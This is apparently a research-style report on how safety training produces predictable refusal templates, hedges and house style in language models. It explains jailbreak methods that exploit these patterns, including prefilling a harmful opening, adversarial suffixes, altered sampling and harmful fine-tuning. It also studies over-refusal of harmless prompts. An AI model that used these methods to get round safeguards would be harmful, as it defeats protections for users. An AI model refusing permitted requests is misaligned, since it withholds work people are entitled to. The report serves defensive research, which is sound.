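# Predictable patterns in language model outputs caused by safety training, and how they can be exploited

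## What safety training is and what counts as a regularity

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through a series of training stages. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, add warnings and qualify its answers. The resulting behavior is often regular. For example, a model that declines one request tends to decline the next in nearly the same words.

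Someone who can predict how a model will refuse might be able to identify the model behind an anonymous service, make it refuse more or less often, or bypass its refusals. Whether this works in practice depends partly on where the patterns come from, because the training that makes a model safer also changes much else about it.

### How developers build a model, and where the safety examples go

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (Xu and Parhi, 2025) describes how it generates them. The model takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It can pick the most likely token every time, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same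 question can get different answers on different runs. Multiplying the probabilities of a reply's tokens gives the probability of the whole reply, so for any question the model defines a probability distribution over all possible replies.

Developers first train the model to predict text from billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This pre-training produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering or refusing questions. All later training is called post-training.

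Most companies say little about their post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI, however, released the data and intermediate models for every stage of training its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*), which gives the best public view of where safety examples enter training. The largest model took about 47 days of pre-training and nine of post-training.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts came from collections of safety prompts. DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model, generated the replies.

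Preference training comes next. The developer shows the model two replies to the same prompt and trains it to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, gives the general aim as maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

x is the prompt, y is the reply, and r is a score for how good the reply is. π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term penalizes π for moving away from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. For Olmo 3 Think, the "better" reply to every prompt, including safety prompts, came from a large Qwen model and the "worse" one from a very small Qwen model. At this stage, the model therefore learned about refusing only from the differences between a strong model's answers and a weak one's.

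The last stage is reinforcement learning. In the version now common, the model writes several replies to one prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the replies that beat the group's average more likely. This stage can train safety directly, though Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no safety category. In an experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight replies to each of a set of harmful prompts. The developers discarded every prompt whose replies were all safe or all unsafe, because the model could learn nothing from it.

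| Stage of Olmo 3 Think (7B) | Prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4.0% |
| Preference training | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | none listed | – |

The counts are a poor guide to the effects. On the institute's own safety tests, the 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 65.3 after preference training and 68.8 after a first run of reinforcement learning. Extending that run from 750 steps to 2,300 raised the score to 83.6. The chat data may have included a few safety prompts, since part of it came from the same older collection as Olmo's safety prompts. Even so, most of the gain came in a stage that mainly rewarded mathematics, code, following instructions and good conversation.

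Some base models have also been trained on safety data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced *RefuseWeb*, a dataset of harmful web pages turned into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines. Developers can mix these dialogues into pre-training data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) did so with small models, starting at the beginning of pre-training or after 20% or 60% of it, so the base models were trained on refusals long before they were trained to be assistants. The Olmo 3 team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning late in its base model's pre-training.

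### Wording, answers and activations

In this report, a regularity is a feature of a model's outputs or internal states that an observer can predict before seeing them. Its strength is how much better an observer who knows the model can guess the feature than one who does not. Regularities occur at three levels.

Wording is the most visible regularity. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes standard refusals as brief and uniform in style, so anyone who expects a refusal can make a fair guess at its wording.

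The second level is the distribution of answers, meaning what the model tends to say regardless of wording. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model on roughly a thousand examples and then asked it for 100 metaphors about time. It compared time to a river in 48% of them, although the only metaphor for time in the fine-tuning data compared it to a sandwich. Other topics were less predictable. The model compared nostalgia to a photograph in 46% of cases, but its most common image for hope, a window, appeared in only 13%. These patterns don't involve refusals, and regularities in a safety-trained model need not either.

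The third level is inside the model. At each layer and each position in the text, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a direction in that space with which the activations line up closely when the prompt is harmful and hardly at all when it is harmless. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Someone who can read the activations can therefore predict a good deal about the reply before the model produces any of it.

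A model can be regular at one level and varied at another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen stories per prompt from Olmo 3 before and after post-training. The Think model's score for variety of phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only repeated phrases would therefore suggest that post-training made the model less predictable, although its stories became more alike in meaning, which is what most readers care about.

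### Identification, control and attack

A regularity might help an outsider with identification (working out which model produced a text or which family the model descends from), control (turning a behaviour up or down), or attack (making the model fail). These are separate achievements, and each needs its own evidence. People often treat evidence of identification as evidence that an attack is possible, because they assume anything predictable must be exploitable.

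A model can be easy to recognise without being easy to exploit. If a model answered every harmful request with the same odd sentence and never gave in, a single refusal would be enough to recognise it, but knowing the sentence wouldn't help anyone get the forbidden answer. A model that worded each refusal differently but gave in as soon as the user rephrased the request would be hard to recognise by its refusals but easy to exploit.

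Identification can be misleading when one model learns from another's outputs. Olmo 3 Think learned its refusals from replies that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, so a familiar phrase in an Olmo refusal might point to DeepSeek-R1 instead of Olmo. Control also has legitimate uses. A developer whose model refuses harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones (over-refusal) may reduce refusals with the same technique that an attacker uses to remove them.

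The familiar attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Other attacks aim to stop a service from working for its legitimate users, and Xu and Parhi classify these attacks on availability separately from jailbreaks. A very dependable refusal is a good defence against jailbreaks, but it exposes a service to attacks on availability if an outsider can trigger it at will in somebody else's conversation.

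### What the observer can see

All of this depends on what access a person has to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the usual terms. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and study the outputs, as any customer of a chat service can. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. Some access falls between the two, such as a service that also reveals token probabilities. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developers built and deployed the system.

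Anyone can download an open-weight model and so have white-box access to it. Most research on activations uses these models. Its findings may not apply to a closed service, because someone who can only type cannot use a method that reads or edits activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that inputs developed on open models can also succeed against closed ones, whereas interventions on one model's internal representations tend not to transfer to another model. Text attacks do not transfer reliably, however. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak's success on a second model depends on how strong it was on the first and on how similarly the two models represent the same text.

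Findings can also fail to carry over from the outputs to the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box tests have the advantage of showing how a system behaves in practice. But companies often add filters to the system that block harmful inputs or outputs, and a filter can return the same message every time. An outsider who collects a hundred identical refusals from a commercial chatbot therefore learns how the product behaves, but can't tell from the messages alone whether safety training had any part in them.

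### The attribution problem

The same doubt hangs over much of the research, including research with full access to the weights. To find out what safety training does, most studies compare a base model with its finished, post-trained version. The trouble is that the finished version has also learned to follow instructions, hold a conversation, lay out its answers and please its graders. Write B for some measurement on the base model, F for the same measurement on the finished model, and N for a model that went through the same post-training with the safety examples left out. Then

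F − B = (N − B) + (F − N)

Safety training accounts for the second bracket only. The usual study measures F − B and has no N.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked the base and finished versions of Qwen3-14B the same factual questions, ten times each. All ten answers fell into a single cluster for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the finished one. Liu takes this to confirm "the causal role of alignment". The result is good evidence that post-training narrows answers in this model, but "alignment" here covers all the training between the two versions, and Fortier and colleagues argue that much of the narrowing is already latent in base models.

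Splitting post-training into stages only partly separates the effects of safety training from those of other training. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes a common pattern in which fine-tuning establishes broad behaviour and preference training then adjusts style, safety and quality together. A change that appears during preference training could therefore come from any of these three adjustments.

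Simply comparing a model's rate of unsafe answers with its base model's can mislead about the effect of safety training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, put harmful requests to twelve 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. The rate for the ordinary chat version was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.9% in the final release. But the rate also fell, to 10.3%, in a model that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning on following precise instructions. It rose to 55.7% in a model trained the same way on general chat.

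Given the 10.3% result, we cannot attribute the whole fall from 39.0% to 3.9% to safety examples. But this does not establish that instruction-following makes models safe. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so a model that answers badly can score well without declining anything. Latif and colleagues also warn that the models differ in both data and objectives, and that the comparisons do not isolate causes.

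The problem is worse for closed models, because outsiders have no base version to compare with. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the effect of post-training in these models therefore can't be separated from the effects of other differences between models.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a better control, a baseline model trained for helpfulness alone. It measures how much of the safety-trained models' gain over that baseline remains after subsequent helpfulness training, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Most of it remained. The paper measured a safety score, but the same design would work just as well for regularities. Researchers could post-train two copies of one base model, leaving the safety examples out of one, and compare how easy the two are to predict. Olmo 3's public data makes this feasible, but the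 comparison would not be perfectly clean, because deleting the safety prompts would still leave any refusals that DeepSeek-R1 gave in the ordinary chat examples.

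## Refusal templates and the opening words of a reply

Regular wording is easiest to study in refusals. Anyone can count how often a model opens with the same phrase. Researchers can also write their own safety examples, change one part of them and see how the trained model changes. This avoids much of the attribution problem, because the models differ only in their safety examples.

### Refusals, templates, rationales and policies

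A model refuses when it does not deliver what the user asked for. A refusal template is a stock phrase for refusing, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A rationale is the stated reason for refusing, which many replies omit. A policy is the developer's rule about which requests the model should decline.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, label these features separately. They count a reply as a refusal only if it fails to deliver what the user requested, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then help anyway. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting each reasoning mode as a separate model, and had GPT-5.5 label the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason and 23% gave no reason. 6% mentioned the model's own rules or guidelines, so users seldom learn the policy from a refusal.

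In another 2% of cases the model wrote nothing, because the provider's filter blocked the request and returned an error. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a defence that sorts requests by risk before the model answers and returns the same apology, instead of an error, to every request it rates as high-risk. The designers chose fixed wording for consistency and to avoid leaking information.

### Counting the openings

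In *From Threat to Tool*, Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) gave three small chat models 2,000 harmful prompts and tallied the first few words of each safe reply.

| Model | Two most common openings | Ten most common openings together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | "I can't accommodate that request" (249), "I can't fulfill that request" (246) | 1,119 |
| Mistral (7B) | "It's important to note that" (192), "I'm an AI and I" (83) | 701 |
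| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | "I'm sorry, but I cannot" (240), "I'm really sorry, but I" (90) | 576 |

All ten of Llama's most common openings start with "I can't", so at least 56% of its replies to the prompts began that way. At least 25% of Qwen's replies began with "I'm sorry" or "I'm really sorry". Mistral's most common opening, "It's important to", began at least 16% of its replies.

These counts are of safe replies, some of which were not refusals. "I'm really sorry to hear" probably introduces sympathy, and "It's important to note" can introduce an answer as easily as a refusal. Mistral also refuses less often than Llama. On four other sets of harmful prompts, with no attack, it gave harmful replies about 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for Llama. Mistral's stock opening is probably better described as a hedge than as a refusal template.

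The first token of a reply is sometimes enough to identify a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined replies to open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began the large majority of its refusals with the token "I", but almost none of its other replies, more than half of which began with "The" or "To". For Qwen3-8B, the tokens that indicated a refusal were "I" and "As", the latter from "As a language model".

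Researchers use this regularity to measure refusals. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of a short list of phrases, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "it's not ethical". The method needs few resources, but it misses refusals that open with other words. That list would miss Qwen's second most common opening, "I'm really sorry, but I", and "I'm not going to help with this", which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Li and colleagues' study. A model can therefore look less restrictive by this measure when only its wording has changed.

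The wording of refusals has changed a good deal. GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, and 72% of those were identical. It apologised in 94% of refusals, compared with 40% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-5.3. Anthropic's models apologised in over 90% of refusals in early 2024 and in 1% or less in 2026. Li and colleagues describe the newer models' refusals as more varied and more often built around a reason. They suggest that the older, more uniform style may reflect cruder safety training, but developers publish too little about their training to check this.

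An observer can no longer guess the exact wording of the newer refusals but can still make a good guess at their content. GPT-5.3 offered to help with something else in 85% of its refusals, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical or legal reason in 92%. When the researchers later collected new replies from 13 of the models, using a partly different set of prompts, each model's mix of apologies, offers and criticisms barely changed (the correlation was 0.98).

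### Shallow safety alignment

In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, which they called shallow safety alignment. They tested Llama 2 and Gemma, both now old models, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's chat version opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

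In their first experiment, the researchers wrote the beginning of a refusal and let the base models, which had no safety training, continue it. GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

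When its reply began with five or six words of refusal, a base model looked nearly as safe as a chat model. This makes sense, since people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked, and the base model has learned from what people write. Training could therefore make a model look safe just by making those few words likely.

To find out whether real chat models work this way, the researchers compared each one with its base model token by token. They took a harmful question and a harmful answer that another model had written, and gave both models the question and the answer's first k − 1 tokens. They then measured how far the two models disagreed about token k, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

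D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v) log [ p_chat(v) / p_base(v) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. p_chat(v) and p_base(v) are the probabilities that the chat and base models give to v as the next token. D_k is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the chat model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. If there were only two possible tokens, and the chat model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the base model gave them 0.1 and 0.9, D_k would be about 1.76, using natural logarithms.

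For both Llama and Gemma, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so a few tokens into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were much closer to those of a model with no safety training.

Like other comparisons between a base model and its finished version, though, this one can't show that safety examples caused the early peak.

Safety training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely just by making its first token very unlikely. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but little prevents it from continuing one that has already begun. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. When given 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

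Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data and the scoring. People who write example replies don't start to explain how to build a weapon and then refuse halfway through, so the data has no examples of recovering from a bad opening. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening for the scoring to correct.

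They also found that six training updates on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. The researchers then repeated this kind of attack with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, which was much stronger on the first five tokens than on the rest. After full training on the harmful examples, 88.9% of replies were harmful without the penalty and 4.6% with it. This is stronger evidence than the KL measurement, because the researchers intervened on the early tokens and saw the effect on safety.

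### Training a model to recover

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tried training the model on harmful openings followed by refusals. They wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful question, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came directly after the question, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The training data also included harmless questions with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it useful.

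| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (330-instruction set) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (330-instruction set) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

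AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other collections of harmful requests. Retraining made the model slightly less helpful in general, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% on a test of general helpfulness. It improved safety most against bad openings like those the model had practised on, and against unusual sampling settings, which make an unlikely opening more likely. The optimised prompts still worked almost a fifth of the time, and the retrained model remained vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

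Later work has mostly accepted the finding and argued about its cause. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace it to language models' basic tendency to carry on as they began. Training a model to imitate a reply raises each correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A base model seldom opens with "I cannot", so training pushes that opening up strongly. After that opening, the base model already gives much of what follows a high probability, so the later tokens get a weaker push.

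The paper's proof assumes that p gets arbitrarily close to 1 after the first few tokens. In the two Llama base models the researchers measured, p rose quickly but levelled off at around 0.5. They regard this as a softer version of the same effect, which seems fair. But at p = 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument is better at explaining why the opening gets the most training than why the rest would get almost none.

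Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage inserted partway through a refusal could make the rest of the reply harmful, even after a long stretch of refusing, so depth is not enough. The model continued from the most recent text, just as it does at the start of a reply. They conclude that a model has to learn to recover at any point in a reply, and they propose training it on the harmful insertions it handles worst.

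It is less clear whether a model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones once it has begun to comply. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations just before the reply. When the researchers forced the model to open by agreeing, the classifier's accuracy fell to slightly above chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, reports that the distinction can still be detected deep into a reply. The researchers re-inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and the activations at that marker easily separated harmful from harmless cases. Activations at the ordinary tokens of the reply separated them much less clearly.

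Both results can be right, because a classifier trained on activations at one position can fail at another if the model represents the same information differently there. The second result suggests that the model still represents the harm, or can compute it again, without using that information as it writes.

Concentrating the effect of safety training early in a reply may not be a flaw in itself. *ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety decision near the start of the reply but moves it away from the refusal phrase. The model first writes an assessment of the request and an explicit decision, which then governs the answer. The difference between models with and without this training is spread across the assessment and peaks around the decision. On this view, ordinary safety training is vulnerable because so much depends on whether the reply begins with an apology.

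### Separating the statement from the reason

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the stock wording, because the apology, its position and the decision to refuse all change together. Kim and Kim (2026) separated these factors in *Refuse without Refusal*, a study of over-refusal. For example, a model that learns to refuse "How do I shoot someone?" might also refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

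They hypothesized that a prompt carries two signals, its meaning and its surface wording. In safety data, the same opening apology repeatedly follows prompts containing words like "kill" and "steal". The model may learn to link the apology to those words, since that is easier than learning what makes a request harmful. In the public safety dataset that Kim and Kim used, 1,922 of 2,163 replies opened with a refusal statement followed by a rationale.

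The experiments started from four base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) so that no earlier chat training could interfere. Each was trained on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The requests stayed the same throughout, but a larger Llama model rewrote the safety replies to keep or remove the refusal statement, keep or remove the rationale, or move the refusal statement, changing as little else as possible.

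The researchers then measured compliance, the share of prompts the model answered. It should be low on the harmful requests in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and high on XSTest and OKTest, whose prompts sound harmful but are not. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety replies in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
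| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Rationale, then statement | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Statement only | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rationale only | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Removing one formulaic sentence from 256 examples raised compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts from 0.39 to 0.71, while compliance with AdvBench stayed at 0.02. XSTest compliance rose by 0.24 to 0.28 in the other three models. Moving the sentence away from the start, instead of removing it, gave Llama about two-thirds of the benefit, so the template's position matters as well as its presence.

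On the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct, Llama's compliance rose from 0.02 to 0.06 and Mistral's from 0.00 to 0.06, while Gemma's and Qwen's barely changed. When GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead, Llama's compliance rose from 0.00 to 0.02. The increase may be real, but it is far smaller than the change on harmless prompts.

Several follow-up tests rule out simpler explanations. Replies with only a rationale are longer than replies with only a statement, so Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which made the two about equal in length. Compliance on XSTest was then 0.74, slightly higher than with the full rationale. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference. Increasing the safety examples from 256 to 2,048 lowered Llama's XSTest compliance from 0.48 to 0.16 when it trained on statements only, but compliance stayed at 0.70 when it trained on rationales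 only.

The content of the rationale also mattered. XSTest compliance reached 0.80 when the rationale named the requested act ("Counterfeiting money is illegal"), but 0.66 when it only called "this kind of behavior" illegal. A generic reason is closer to another template because it gives the model less to learn about the request.

### Evidence for surface cues

If the fixed wording lowers compliance, a fixed opening unrelated to refusal should also lower it somewhat. Kim and Kim tested this by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of the rationales. Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 0.71 to 0.44, almost as low as with an apology. When they replaced the stock apology with 15 differently worded refusals, compliance was 0.55, higher than with the single template but well below the level with no refusal statement.

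Varying the wording worked less well in the other models. It barely improved Gemma's results on harmless prompts. Mistral improved on XSTest, from 0.49 to 0.63, but its compliance with the harmful prompts in AdvBench also rose, from 0.01 to 0.10. Paraphrasing the template is therefore not a dependable fix.

The most direct test used five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". For each word, the researchers trained a model on 256 safety replies and included a refusal statement only in the replies to requests containing that word, about 51 of them. They then tested 50 harmless prompts containing each word. When the refusal statement was attached to "shoot", Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" prompts fell from 0.88 to 0.72. It stayed between 0.88 and 0.90 when the statement was attached to any of the other words.

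Kim and Kim say that compliance on the other words stayed largely the same, but "money" is an exception. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" prompts was 0.60 with no refusal statements. It fell to 0.36 when the statement was attached to "money", and to 0.42 when it was attached to any of the other four words. The statement seems to link refusal to the particular word and also to make the model somewhat more likely to refuse in general.

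The entropy of the first token, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens, also fits this account. It is zero when one token has all the probability. On AdvBench, Llama's entropy averaged 0.04 with the statement and rationale and 1.11 with the rationale alone. On the harmless XSTest prompts, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84. The template made the model's opening much more predictable, even for requests it should have answered.

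For the second measurement, the researchers blanked out parts of each harmless prompt in turn to see which words most affected that first-token distribution, then sorted the results by hand. For the model trained with refusal statements, risky words mattered most in 61% of 79 XSTest prompts, and words that carried the meaning mattered most in 9%. For the model trained with rationales alone, words that carried the meaning mattered most in 99%.

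The rule for judging replies to harmless prompts may exaggerate the main result. It counted any reply with a disclaimer or apology as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer. For example, when asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips, and this counted as a refusal. A model trained to apologise will do worse under that rule. The rule matched human judgements well, though the human raters followed similarly strict criteria. However, the rule can't be the reason "Thank you for asking!" had nearly the same effect, since that phrase is neither an apology nor a disclaimer.

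### Over-refusal and jailbreaks are different problems

If stock wording makes a model attend to the wrong features of a request, it might also make jailbreaks easier. Kim and Kim tested their models on four collections of harmful and adversarially worded prompts. The table shows the average share of prompts that each model complied with, so lower is safer.

| Model | Statement only | Statement and rationale | Rationale only |
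|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

Removing the statement while keeping the rationale changed the average by only 0.01 in every model. The same edit had raised Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts by 0.32. Stock wording can thus teach a model to react to surface cues without causing its vulnerability to jailbreaks. Removing the rationale did more harm in Llama and Mistral, which suggests that the protection comes from learning why a request is dangerous.

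This does not contradict Qi and colleagues, because their attacks changed the opening of the reply, whereas Kim and Kim's tests changed the wording of the request. A model trained only on rationales has no stock apology to bypass, but its safety training could still act mainly on the first few tokens. Kim and Kim did not test what happens when someone else writes the start of the model's reply.

A model can have a refusal template without over-refusing. Kim and Kim also tested the official chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, which often opens with "I can't". It answered 85% of the harmless XSTest prompts and only 7% of the harmful AdvBench ones. Its developer trained it on far more than 256 safety examples and has not published the data, so outsiders can't tell which part of that training kept the template from spreading to harmless requests.

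## Hedging, house style and the narrowing of answers

Chat models answer more often than they refuse, and their ordinary answers can be predictable too. A hedge is wording that qualifies an answer, such as a warning, a disclaimer or an expression of uncertainty. House style is the vocabulary, tone and layout that a model habitually uses across topics. Homogenisation is a narrowing of the range of answers, so that people who ask the same question get much the same reply.

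Homogenisation can happen within one model or across several, and the first doesn't imply the second. A convenient measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it as

C = Σ_a p(a)²

where p(a) is the probability of answer a. A model that picks evenly among ten answers has C = 0.1, and one that always gives the same answer has C = 1. To compare two models, draw one answer from each and replace p(a)² with p(a)q(a), where q(a) is the second model's probability.

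Fortier and colleagues prompted base models to write metaphors as an assistant would. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of cases, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%. Two Llama answers therefore use the same image at least 76% of the time, and two Olmo answers at least 72%, but a Llama answer and an Olmo answer match at most 24% of the time. For metaphors about doubt, however, Llama, Olmo and Qwen3 all favoured a shadow.

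### How often models hedge

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tracked medical disclaimers back to 2022 in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They asked models from four different years 500 health questions, three times each, and counted explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional.

| Year of release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer | Highest single model |
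|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | GPT-4, 16.5% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.2% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.1% |

The trend is clearly downward, but the averages depend heavily on a few models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 average. Disclaimers were also more common on some topics than others. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety.

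Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, still included disclaimers in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the kind of image, which would put a simple average of the four models near 10%.

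Their count also leaves out advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) counted it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. In July 2025 they sent 227 patient questions to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3 gave no explicit disclaimers in the first study, yet 89% of its answers in the second told the patient to see a doctor, in some cases urgently. Reis and colleagues tested no models from 2022, so their results don't show whether caution as a whole has fallen.

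Disclaimer rates also vary with the task. In Sharma and colleagues' test, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o added no disclaimers to its answers about mammograms, while *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every text answer about low back pain and to none of their answers about images, though each model was asked only five image questions.

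Developers also adjust hedging on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a release announcement, promises fewer refusals, caveats and moralising preambles after complaints from users. In one example, a question about the trajectory of a long-distance arrow, the older model began with a long account of what it could not help with, while the newer one went straight to the physics. Later post-training can therefore remove hedges as well as add them, so a drop in disclaimers may reflect a product decision.

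Expressions of uncertainty differ from warnings. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a full version and in a version with a key detail missing. Without being asked to state their confidence, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the errors had no hedge.

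Removing the key detail raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%. The share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the probability that a wrong answer scores higher for hedging than a right one, with ties counting as half.

The models had instructions to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedges. The two raters also agreed poorly on this label at first and scored it again after rereading the definitions. Still, the result fits the earlier work that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews, in which models gave helpful, decisive answers instead of admitting doubt. The common complaint that chatbots hedge everything applies better to their warnings on sensitive subjects than to their statements of uncertainty. In Sadi and colleagues'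 tests, those warnings were no less common when the user claimed to be a physician or researcher.

### Favourite words and the people who rate them

House style is most visible in vocabulary. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when writing abstracts. The words were not especially common in the kinds of text that developers probably train on. Human feedback was considered a possible cause, but a first experiment with raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have grown wary of "delve".

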